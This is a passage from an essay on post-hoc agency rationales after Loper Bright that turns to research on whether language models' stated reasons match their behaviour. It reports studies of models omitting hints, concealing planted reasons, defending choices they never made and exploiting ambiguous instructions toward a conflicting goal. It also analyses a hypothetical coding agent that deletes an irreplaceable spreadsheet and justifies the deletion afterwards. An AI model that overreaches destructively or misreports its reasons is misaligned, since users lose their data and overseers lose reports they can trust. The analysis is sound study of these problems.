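Scalia's objection goes too far as a criticism of Skidmore in general. People often give weight to an expert's conclusion beyond the arguments they can check for themselves. A judge who finds two readings about equally good might reasonably prefer the one that specialists reached after careful study and have applied for thirty years without trouble, because the study and experience are evidence that it is right. But a reading that first appears in a brief usually comes with no such evidence, since the judge cannot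 tell how carefully the agency considered it and it has no record of consistency. Scalia was therefore nearly right about litigating positions. The agency's lawyers may still be able to explain useful facts about how a program works, but otherwise the agency has to rely on the quality of its argument.

If so, the split Hubbard found was mostly about what to call the same process. It would still matter if the agency could prove, perhaps with internal documents, that its specialists had worked out the reading before the lawsuit. The Second Circuit's approach allows a court to consider that proof. The Ninth Circuit's rule might exclude it if the agency had never officially adopted the reading.

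### What Loper Bright changed

The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in a dispute about herring boats. Federal law lets the National Marine Fisheries Service require fishing boats to carry observers who collect data, but does not say whether the owners of Atlantic herring boats have to pay them. The Service decided that they did, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day, and two appeals courts upheld the rule under *Chevron*. The justices held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, and sent the cases back without deciding who should pay.

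*Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*, which removed much of the reason to fight over whether a reading in a brief could qualify for *Chevron* deference, but agencies can still ask courts to give their readings persuasive weight under *Skidmore*. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, filed in *Beaird*, argues that the Court should end *Auer* deference but that *Skidmore* respect is compatible with *Loper Bright*, because it lets courts learn from an agency without handing over the decision. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (2026), an article on how the justices applied *Loper Bright* in their next term, is less favorable to *Skidmore*, referring to "so-called" *Skidmore* deference and emphasizing independent review.

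In *Rosenthal* the SEC failed with a reading it had never published, but a recent case shows that even a reading it has held for years may not settle the matter. A person must receive compensation to be an "investment adviser", and the SEC has long maintained that expecting a share of the profits is enough. A trial court adopted this view and held a defendant liable. According to the National Law Review's *Second Circuit Applies Loper Bright to Reject Reliance on SEC Definition* (2026), the appeals court vacated that ruling because judges have to interpret the definition for themselves. Law360's *How 2nd Circ. Gave Loper Bright Real Force in SEC Cases* adds that the trial court could still agree with the SEC, as long as it does its own analysis.

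### Early readings and late ones

The age of a reading still matters, though. In *Loper Bright*, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that an agency's reading "may be especially useful" if the agency issued it around the time of the statute and has kept it since. The Court also criticized *Chevron* for making judges defer to agencies that kept changing their readings.

The Court's view that a statute has one best meaning, fixed when Congress enacted it, explains why. On that view, officials who interpreted the statute at the time can offer evidence of its meaning, because they may have helped draft it and they used the language as their contemporaries did. Consistency helps because a reading that has survived several administrations is less likely to reflect what any one of them wanted. The early Medicare regulations in *Good Samaritan* would deserve weight for both reasons.

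This is almost the reverse of *Smiley*, where a delay of more than a century did not matter because deference rested on a presumed delegation. Without that presumption, a late regulation carries weight only if it is persuasive, and its lateness counts against it.

But a reading can be late in two ways, and *Loper Bright* addresses only the first, when it comes long after the statute was passed. In *Bowen* and *Chenery*, the problem was that the reading or reason came after the agency had acted. The Comptroller's late-fee rule was a very new interpretation of a very old statute, but it was not an attempt to justify anything the Comptroller had already done. The opposite can also happen. Suppose Congress passes a law in March, an agency fines a company under it in May, and the agency's lawyers first explain their reading in a brief in July. That reading comes within months of the statute, but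 it is still a litigating position. A judge might learn something from it about how officials understood the new law, but would have good reason to ask whether they held that understanding in May.

An agency that first states its interpretation in a brief also cannot show consistency, except by pointing to its past practice. And agencies that change course now have to argue that their earlier view was mistaken. In E&E News' *Chevron's demise could snarl Trump environmental agenda*, a lawyer for the Pacific Legal Foundation discusses an Interior Department proposal to stop automatically protecting plants and animals listed as threatened. The Department said its long-standing practice did not fit the "single, best meaning" of the Endangered Species Act. Under *Chevron*, the lawyer said, the Department could just have switched to another interpretation.

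The D.C. Circuit has nevertheless made it easier, in one respect, for agencies to change position. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the court held in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* that where Congress has given an agency no discretion over a provision, a court has no reason to ask why the agency changed its reading, because the court will decide the meaning anyway. That is compatible with *Loper Bright*. The agency does not have to justify the change, but it loses the support that a consistent reading would have given it.

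### May lawyers defend an old decision with a new legal argument?

The *Chenery* rule raises a different problem, because it can stop a court from upholding an agency's action on a new ground, even a good one. Under *Chevron* the rule fitted statutory questions fairly well. An ambiguous statute gave the agency a choice among reasonable readings, so it made sense to require the agency, not its lawyers, to choose. After *Loper Bright* the agency usually has no such choice, so a judge who accepts the lawyers' new argument about meaning is not taking over the agency's decision. The judge is in much the same position as an appeals court that affirms a correct judgment for a different reason.

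Courts had been doing something like this all along. In *Camp*, *Bowen* and *Alaska* the judges considered the lawyers' new readings on their merits, gave them no deference, and found them wrong. They did not say what they would have done if the readings had been right.

Two recent D.C. Circuit cases come closer to answering that. *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA*, in which Judge Henderson doubted that *Chenery* covers pure questions of law, concerned a 2020 rule about when a company may modify a polluting plant without a permit. The challengers argued that because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had relied on its discretion under *Chevron*, the court could not now uphold the rule as the best reading of the Clean Air Act. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the panel did not have to decide whether *Chenery* applied, because the EPA had also described its reading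 as the best one when it issued the rule. The judges also doubted that the EPA would have given up a rule it considered lawful and desirable just because it could not count on deference.

*Kentucky v. EPA* (2026) went further. *Cert. Petition Chamber v. EPA*, in which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the Supreme Court to reverse, describes the case from the losing side. The Clean Air Act requires a "thorough review" of certain air quality standards every five years, and the next sentence lets the EPA act "earlier or more frequently". In 2020 the EPA finished a thorough review and left the main annual limit on fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic meter. After a change of president, it reopened the question, looked at a selection of newer studies, and in 2024 lowered the limit to 9. It claimed the "earlier or more frequently" sentence let it skip the thorough review.

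At oral argument, one judge suggested that the power came from a different subsection, which allows the EPA to revise standards "in the same manner as promulgated". After another change of president, the EPA told the court that its own rule was unlawful and that it had never relied on that subsection alone to avoid a thorough review. The court still upheld the rule under that subsection. In a footnote, it held that *Chenery* was "inapplicable" to questions of statutory construction, and added that the EPA had in any case cited the subsection when explaining why it could not consider costs.

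The Chamber objects that *Loper Bright* tells judges to decide what a provision means, not "which provision an agency should have invoked". It also says the appeals court's decision conflicts with rulings of two other appeals courts. One is *Apogee Coal* (2024), in which the Seventh Circuit held after *Loper Bright* that *Chenery* still bars judges from searching the statute for other sources of an agency's authority.

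That distinction is useful, but it does not settle the case. Each grant of power may have its own conditions, and an agency that thought it was using one grant may never have considered the conditions of another. But if the agency made every judgment the second grant requires, its only error was citing the wrong provision. The EPA had decided in 2024 that people needed cleaner air and that it could act without a full review. The choice of subsection probably would not have affected either conclusion.

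The Chamber has a stronger argument about costs. It argues that the EPA, which did not have to reopen the standard early, should have weighed the expense and disruption first. The D.C. Circuit held that the Act did not allow the EPA to do so. If that holding was wrong, the EPA left out a discretionary judgment that no court can make for it, and the rule should go back to the agency even if the court was right about the subsection. The Chamber also objects that the parties had not raised the theory the court adopted. Loper Bright requires judges to reach their own view of the law, but that does not mean they should decide a case on a theory the parties have had little chance to test.

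Trial judges have taken different approaches. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. MoneyLion*, which the Americans for Prosperity Foundation also describes, one judge held that *Chenery* no longer limits the arguments a court may consider about what a statute means. In *Matson Navigation v. Department of Transportation*, Judge Moss was more careful, noting that only the Supreme Court can overrule *Chenery*. But he thought he still had to ask whether the agency would have anything left to do on remand once he had interpreted the statute.

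Moss's question is better than a blanket exception for questions of law, because many legal conclusions leave an agency with a choice. If a court decides that a statute *requires* what the agency did, a remand would be pointless whatever reasons the agency gave. If the court decides that the statute only *permits* it, then it matters whether the agency actually chose to do it. In the first *Chenery* case, the Commission had not yet decided whether to use its power under the 1935 Act, and its lawyers could not make that decision for it by offering a better reading of the Act.

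Both D.C. Circuit cases may also be unusual. *Does Loper Bright Apply to the Clean Air Act?* points out that since 1977 the Act has had its own judicial review provision for many air pollution rules. That provision applies in place of the Administrative Procedure Act's and lacks the wording the Supreme Court relied on in *Loper Bright*. Judge Henderson's panel also noted that the Clean Air Act seems more lenient about agencies' procedural errors. Courts reviewing other agencies might therefore have less room to overlook a missing reason.

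Where Congress has given an agency discretion, *Loper Bright* does not help lawyers who offer a new ground in litigation. Bolinder (2026) argues that judges should decide questions of law afresh but be very deferential to policy choices that are "reasonable and reasonably explained". An agency can hardly have reasonably explained a choice that its lawyers are presenting for the first time. It is difficult, however, to tell questions of law from policy choices. *Chevron's Legacy* (2025) predicts that judges will disagree about which reading of a statute is best, and suggests that Congress may sometimes delegate authority without saying so explicitly.

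Early decisions already differ on whether a statute grants discretion. OCWR's *Loper Bright in Action* (2025), an outline from the office that handles workplace complaints in Congress, contrasts *Moctezuma-Reyes*, an immigration case in which the court found no such grant, with *Mayfield*, in which the court found one. *Mayfield* concerned the Labor Department's minimum salary for the overtime exemption that the St. Louis sergeants disputed in *Auer*. Congress told the Secretary to define who counts as an executive, so a court has to respect a reasonable definition that the Secretary has adopted by regulation. If the Department's lawyers proposed a different definition in a brief, the court could not treat it as an exercise of that power, because the Secretary would not have adopted it by regulation.

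## Experiments on whether an AI model's stated reasons are the ones it acted on

Courts seldom find out whether an agency acted on the reason it gave, though the census case was an exception. Researchers have better tools for studying language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. They can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, change one detail of its input, and sometimes trace the computation that produced an answer.

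An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what produced the model's output. It can be plausible, and even correct about its subject, without being faithful. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer because a model generates each piece of text based on the text before it. An explanation that a user asks for afterwards cannot have affected the answer and can at best accurately report what did.

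### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released by the AI company Anthropic in 2024. They built a simplified replacement for the model, with parts they could label, and used it to work out which parts contributed to an answer.

To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, from the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced the computation again for that conversation and found the same two paths.

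The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model having learned the two skills separately. It learned to describe addition by imitating people's written descriptions, but it learned to add without any such text to imitate.

This is a single example from a small model, and the researchers say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Still, it shows that a fluent, sensible explanation can be false as an account of what the model did. Carrying the 1 is a valid way to add and gives the same answer, but the model did not add that way.

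Reasoning written before the answer can fail in the same way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, reports that when a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps matched its internal ones. On a harder problem that required the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

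### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Most researchers cannot trace a model's computation in this way, so they usually test faithfulness using only the model's inputs and outputs. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

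Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2023 and found that models followed such cues without mentioning them. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated it in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

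Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of those cases. A model's developer and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was only 53.9 percent when the hint was that the user favored an answer.

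By a rough keyword count, the models' reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5 percent of the time, but their final answers mentioned it only 28.6 percent of the time. Young takes this to mean that models suppress what they have recognized. That may be too strong, because a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning.

The exact percentages should be read with some caution, because the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points when Young scored the same cases by three methods. The test will also become less informative over time, because stronger models are less likely to follow the hints.

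### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Hints are artificial, and a model whose stated reasons omit a planted hint might still report its other reasons accurately. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, therefore used plain factual questions without hints. They asked whether one thing was larger, later or further south than another, and separately asked the same question with the two things reversed. A model that reasons consistently should answer yes to one question and no to the other.

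In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no, but its stated reason this time was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but the model did not apply the same standard to both questions.

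The researchers put 4,834 such pairs to 15 leading models, asking each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did much worse on one version than the other and its errors followed a general leaning toward yes or no on that kind of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.84 percent without extended reasoning and 0.04 percent (two pairs) with it.

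Arcuschin and colleagues believe that the models leaned toward an answer first and then found arguments for it. They could partly detect this leaning in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began. They acknowledge that the wording of a question might instead change which facts a model recalls, and that those facts might then lead it to a different answer. In that case the reasoning would have shaped the answer, but it would still leave out the effect of the wording.

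On simple factual questions, however, the better models almost never contradicted themselves in this way, and all of them are older than the best models now available. But the test detects only inconsistency, so a model that reached the same wrong answer every time, for a reason it never wrote down, would pass.

### When does a model settle on its answer?

If a model has settled on an answer before it starts to reason, the reasoning may be only a justification. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced a simple test for this, which cuts the reasoning off partway and asks the model for its answer at that point. If the answer was already the final one, the rest of the reasoning had probably not affected it. The researchers added that whether the answer or the reasoning came first does not settle whether an explanation is faithful. A model can reach an answer early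 and then accurately write down why, or it can write reasons first that don't influence what it does next.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model settles on its answer before it writes out its reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to push the model toward a wrong answer, it sometimes made up facts to support the answer and sometimes wrote reasoning from which the answer did not follow.

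*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), on the other hand, found a good deal of real indecision in *agents*, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions. The researchers tracked how the action a model was most likely to take changed as it reasoned. On average, this action changed six times before it settled. It had settled before the reasoning first mentioned an action as the choice in only 37 percent of decisions, so in most decisions the reasoning was not just a defense of a choice already made.

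*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that in earlier research, written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, which may explain the difference. A model can answer an easy question without writing anything down, so whatever it writes may have little to do with the answer.

### Asking for the reason afterwards

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested models' explanations of what they had already done. The researchers gave three models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Each request had an expected item, in this case Einstein, which appeared in more than 99 percent of ordinary answers.

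The researchers then planted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning telling it to leave the item out. One version gave a hateful reason, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. The other gave a plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The models usually left the item out. The researchers then asked them why it was missing and checked whether they gave the planted reason as their own.

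| Model | Planted reason | Lists that still had the item | Explanations that gave the planted reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hateful | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Hateful | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hateful | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The models often wrote that they had chosen scientists from a range of fields, or scientists who did most of their work in that century, instead of giving the planted reason. Those are reasonable criteria for a list, but they cannot explain why the models left Einstein out only when the researchers planted a sentence against him.

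Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment. They found that the smallest model's internal activity during these explanations resembled its activity when it flatters users. The resemblance was moderate and varied a lot from item to item, so it is weak evidence of anything like an intention to deceive. Developers also train models not to write hateful things, and that training alone could explain much of the models' failure to mention the hateful reason. Qwen3-235B gave the plausible reason four times as often, so it was clearly able to report why it had left something out.

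The rates may also be somewhat too low, especially for DeepSeek-R1, because the researchers seem to have asked the question in all 30,000 runs with a planted reason, including those where the item stayed on the list. Because the researchers planted the reasons, the study does not measure how often models misreport reasons of their own.

Another experiment suggests that later explanations are more reliable when the model has an earlier record to draw on. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers showed models ten options and told them to choose one secretly. The models had not chosen one, since every run reached that point with the same text and the same internal state, yet the later answers were spread over the ten options. After naming an option, a model defended whichever one it had named. But when the researchers had written a choice and a reason for it into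 the text beforehand, the model gave that reason. This is not surprising, since the model could read the reason in the text.

### Defending a choice the model did not make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 15 models to pick the better of two responses and then calmly told them they had picked the other one. Nine models almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33 percent of trials.

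In a pilot test, the model DeepSeek-V3 chose Response B and criticized Response A as "unhelpful and repetitive". When falsely told that it had preferred A, it praised A for directly addressing the user's request and complained that B introduced a confusing tangent. Both assessments read like honest reviews, but the second supports a choice the model never made. The model caught the other 99 of the pilot's 100 false statements.

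Wu then had the models first give only the letter of their choice. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement in 51.7 percent of these trials, up from 1.5 percent when its earlier reasons were still in the conversation. Three other models also became significantly easier to mislead, but six still caught almost every false statement. Some models that seem to remember choosing may therefore be doing little more than comparing the statement with what they wrote earlier.

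Wu also ran the experiment on 50 volunteers, who did no better. Wu secretly swapped the response they had chosen before asking them to justify it, and they failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps.

Models do not rely entirely on the written record, however. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. When the researchers had also planted the idea of that word in the model's internal activity earlier in the text, it tended to reply that it had meant the word. Planting the idea later did not have this effect. The model's report therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, as an honest report of an intention should, although the researchers had faked that state.

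Models may also judge an action too kindly when it appears to be their own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate how safe or correct actions were. The models tended to rate the same action more favorably when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented it in a new one. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve insecure computer code. Just telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The study tested ratings, not explanations, but a model that underrates the risk of what it has done is in a poor position to explain why it went ahead. The bias is fairly easy to avoid by asking for the rating in a fresh conversation.

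### Explanations that help predict behavior

Most of these experiments look for failures, so they cannot show how useful explanations are in general. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model predicts heart disease and explains that the patient is old, an observer should expect a different answer for a similar patient who is young.

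They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, business and moral dilemmas. Other models acted as the observers. Each observer saw the first answer and predicted the second, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

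If observers are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the gain is 6 out of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30 percent. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent.

Part of this improvement might come from any sensible explanation, whoever wrote it. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 models, and by less for the other four families. A model's explanations therefore seem to contain a little information about its decisions that another model's explanations lack, but most of the gain did not depend on that information.

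Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled every observer. GPT-5.2, for example, faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. It chose to go straight, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers switched the men and women, it swerved into the men.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) offers more direct evidence that a model can report its own reasons. Models that had learned to give particular weights to attributes when making a choice could state those weights accurately. Further training made their reports more accurate, including for decisions the researchers had not trained them to make.

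It would therefore be wrong to conclude that a model's later explanations are always false. But Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the answer or the explanation came first and combined the results, so their results do not show that explanations given afterwards are as good as those given beforehand. They also tested situations in which a model had no obvious reason to misreport, whereas a model that has just done something its user objects to may have one.

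### Ambiguous instructions

Few of these experiments involve any doubt about what the user meant. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, comes closer, describing five cases in which the user's instruction contained an ambiguous verb. No model pointed out the ambiguity to the user. Some results were harmless only because the model happened to choose the safer meaning. In other cases, models took a destructive verb literally and carried it out. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often this happens.

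In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), researchers gave models a goal that conflicted with the user's request. Some models found an ambiguity in the request and chose the meaning that served that goal. In its written reasoning, Llama 3.1 70B openly considered how best to interpret the word "some" so that it could satisfy the request and still pursue its goal. Its reading was convenient, but it arrived at that reading before it acted.

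No published experiment seems to have recorded how a model reads an ambiguous instruction before it acts and compared that with the reading it gives afterwards. Such an experiment would have to check separately whether the model had acted on the later reading and whether that reading was correct. The later reading could be correct even if the model had not acted on it, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku described a correct method of addition that it had not used.

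## Should an AI's after-the-fact reading of an instruction count for less?

Suppose a researcher tells a coding agent to "clean up the project folder". The folder contains temporary files, abandoned drafts of a script, and a spreadsheet of survey responses named "export_old". None of her scripts refers to the spreadsheet, and she has no other copy. The agent deletes all of it. When she objects, it replies that "clean up" covered unused files and that nothing in the project was using the spreadsheet.

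The researcher is the agent's *principal*, the person whose instructions it should follow. Her case could have gone two ways. With a *prior reading*, the agent notes in its log before the deletion that it interprets "clean up" as removing every file that no script refers to, including data. With an *after-the-fact reading*, the log lists only the commands the agent ran, and the agent first gives the same interpretation in its reply to her.

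The example is plausible. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models, describes a similar case in which a user asks for help cleaning up a desktop and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, warns that a simple request like "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data.

### Justification, good faith and the next task

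The agent may offer its reading to justify the deletion, by arguing that the researcher's instruction covered it. Whether it did depends on her words, the contents of the folder and anything else she had told the agent, not on when the agent thought of the argument. A colleague who had never seen the log could make the same argument. Judges did much the same in *Bowen* and the Alaska moose case, where they gave the lawyers' late readings no deference but still checked whether they were right. Here the argument is weak in both versions, because few people who ask for a tidier folder want to lose data they cannot replace.

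The researcher may also use the reading to judge the agent's good faith, meaning whether it acted on the reading it now gives her. That affects how far she can trust its next report. Language models often give sensible reasons that cannot have produced what they did, so a sensible reply after the deletion is weak evidence. A note written before the deletion is better evidence, though models can also write reasoning that does not affect what they do next. The note can also count against the agent if it mentions that the spreadsheet seems to be the only copy, because the agent had then identified the danger and went ahead anyway.

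The reading can also guide the next task. If the researcher is about to give the agent another folder, an explanation it first gives today may help her predict how it will interpret "clean up" this time, and she can correct it. If she says it must never delete data, that replaces the agent's reading. But an excuse should not become a rule just because she didn't object to it. OpenAI ranks the messages in a conversation by authority and gives the assistant's own messages none. Its models should not let their earlier messages influence how they interpret higher-ranking instructions.

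### An illustrative calculation

An invented example shows how much the two kinds of reading can differ as evidence. Suppose reviewers examine 100 of the agent's acts and find that 90 were within its instructions. The log contains a matching reading from before the act for 90 percent of those 90 acts but for only 10 percent of the other ten, perhaps because an agent that oversteps has often slipped or never considered what the instruction meant. After-the-fact readings are much easier to produce. When reviewers ask for one, the agent offers it for 99 percent of the acts within its instructions and 95 percent of the others.

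| What the reviewers find | Good acts | Bad acts | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A matching prior reading | 81 | 1 | 98.8% |
| No matching prior reading | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| An after-the-fact reading | 89.1 | 9.5 | 90.4% |
| No after-the-fact reading | 0.9 | 0.5 | 64% |

The same result follows from multiplying odds:

new odds = old odds × (rate among good acts ÷ rate among bad acts)

The odds that an act was good start at 9 to 1. A matching reading given before the act is nine times as common among good acts as among bad ones, so it raises the odds to 81 to 1. An after-the-fact reading is only 1.04 times as common among good acts, so it raises them only to about 9.4 to 1.

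On these numbers, the late reading is almost no evidence for or against the agent, and the researcher would be wrong to trust the agent less merely because it explained itself. In the second version, the lack of a matching note in the log should worry her. That alone reduces her confidence from 90 to 50 percent, and the agent's later explanation does very little to restore it.

The starting figure also matters, because deleting an only copy is not typical of an agent's acts, most of which are harmless. If only half of such deletions were within instructions, a matching prior reading would raise confidence to 90 percent, while an after-the-fact reading would leave it at about 51 percent.

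Nobody seems to have measured these rates for real agents. They could change if developers rewarded agents for having matching notes, since the agents might then learn to write notes that match almost anything.

### Reasons to discount a late reading

An instruction to "clean up" files could mean sorting them into subfolders, removing temporary files, or removing everything unused. Only the third reading would permit deleting the spreadsheet. An agent defending itself after the deletion therefore has a reason to favor that reading, whereas beforehand it had less reason to favor any of the three.

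Research on how models apply written rules suggests that this freedom to choose is considerable. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, asked five language models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the "constitution", the list of principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The researchers also told the models to use particular strategies from legal interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly or according to its purpose. Changing the strategy could change the verdict for the same rule and conversation. An agent that can pick its strategy after seeing the result will often find one that excuses what it did.

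Writing the reading down first limits this freedom but doesn't eliminate it, because an agent may favor an outcome from the start, like the model that chose a convenient meaning of "some" before acting on it.

The researcher has also lost her chance to object. If the agent had shown her its reading first, she could have replied "not the data" in a few seconds. Logging the reading beforehand doesn't help if she never opens the log. To give her a chance to object, the agent has to show her the reading and allow her time to answer, which it didn't do in either version of the case.

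Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument for requiring reasons in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research on using law to design AI systems. Using administrative law as one example, they argue that giving reasons partly compensates for the public's limited ability to oversee officials as they act. A user has a similarly limited ability to oversee an agent that runs hundreds of commands while she is at lunch.

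### Reasons not to

A correct reading of an instruction is still correct when the agent offers it late. Suppose the researcher had left a note in the folder months earlier saying that anything with "old" in its name could be deleted. The agent cites the note only after the deletion, and perhaps hadn't opened it before then. Her instructions still authorized the deletion. She might worry about an agent that was right only by luck, but that is a reason to supervise it more closely next time.

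An agent also cannot foresee every question about how an instruction applies to every file. It may learn only halfway through the job that a shortcut in the folder leads to a drive that the whole department uses. If the agent could not have foreseen a question, the lack of a prior reading is little evidence of bad faith, and the fall to 50 percent in the calculation would be much too large. This is a weak defense for the agent in the researcher's case, because deleting a data file with no backup raises an obvious question. A prior reading only has to come before the act it explains, so the agent could have stopped and written one before deleting the file.

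The most serious practical objection is that an agent can record broad readings in advance. It could begin every log by noting that "clean up" may include any deletion, move or edit that seems useful, and nearly everything it did afterwards would match. If 80 percent of bad acts had matching notes instead of 10 percent, finding one would raise confidence only from 90 to 91 percent. Scalia worried similarly about agencies that write vague regulations and settle the details later.

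The best response is to credit only readings specific enough to rule something out. A note that names the spreadsheet, or lists the kinds of file the agent will leave alone, commits the agent to something a reviewer can check. If a note would have fitted any outcome, it deserves no more weight than an explanation the agent gives afterwards.

### Using legal interpretation to check an agent's reading

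Kolt and colleagues describe several ways law could help to design AI systems. One is to adapt methods of legal interpretation, so that a model has a principled way to apply an unclear instruction to a new situation. Another is to borrow legal structures such as the law of agency, which governs employees and others who act on somebody else's behalf. It sometimes requires them to ask their principal what an instruction means. That duty fits the researcher's case better than anything in *Chenery*, because it applies before the agent acts.

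The proposal from He and colleagues is more technical. They ask a group of interpreters whether some conduct complied with a rule, and measure how much the interpreters disagree:

D = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of interpreters who give each verdict. If all five models agree, D is zero. If they split three to two, D is about 0.97 (with base-2 logarithms), close to its maximum of 1 for a yes-or-no question.

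They tried two ways of reducing disagreement. One was to tell all the models to use the same interpretive strategy. Tests of 12 strategies on the five most disputed rules, using 5,000 conversations, found that disagreement on each rule was at or near its highest when the models received no strategy. Many strategies reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few did on others. The other way was to rewrite the rule until models using different strategies agreed more often, roughly as an agency clarifies a vague statute by issuing a regulation. This also made the verdicts more consistent.

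A developer could apply this method to the researcher's instruction without relying on the agent's account. The developer would give several other models the instruction and a description of the folder, and have each assess whether deleting the spreadsheet complied. If they disagreed, the agent should probably have asked. The developer could then rewrite the instruction for the next task, replacing "clean up" with a sentence that the models all interpret the same way.

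But models can agree on a reading that is wrong. All five models that He and colleagues tested leaned toward broad readings overall. Reading a rule against causing harm broadly usually makes a model more careful, but reading a command like "clean up" broadly would make an agent delete more. The rules in the experiment were about how a chatbot should respond, so it is unclear whether models read commands just as broadly.

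Even a protective rule can go wrong if a model reads it too broadly. In another of their examples, GPT-4 played an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, the model shut them in the elevator for their own safety. After being told that some time had passed, it released them, reasoning that keeping them there could do more harm than good.

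### Where the legal analogy fails

The biggest difference is that *Chevron* rested on a presumed delegation from Congress, whereas the researcher did not give the agent authority over the meaning of her words just by being unclear. She probably didn't notice that they were unclear. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about statutes in *Loper Bright*. The argument is stronger here because the agent could have asked her what she meant, while an agency can't ask the Congress of 1864 what it meant by "interest". Kagan's comparison of a regulation to an unclear memo also counts against the agent, because here the researcher, not the agent, wrote the memo.

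The agent therefore deserves nothing close to controlling deference, even in the version with a prior reading. Its note deserves at most some persuasive weight, mainly as evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

It would be different if she had said, "Delete whatever you judge we no longer need." That instruction delegates a choice, so the *Chenery* rule fits quite well. If the agent deleted the spreadsheet because it mistyped a file path, it could not defend the deletion by deciding afterwards that she no longer needed the data. That judgment might be sensible, but she had asked the agent to make it before deleting anything.

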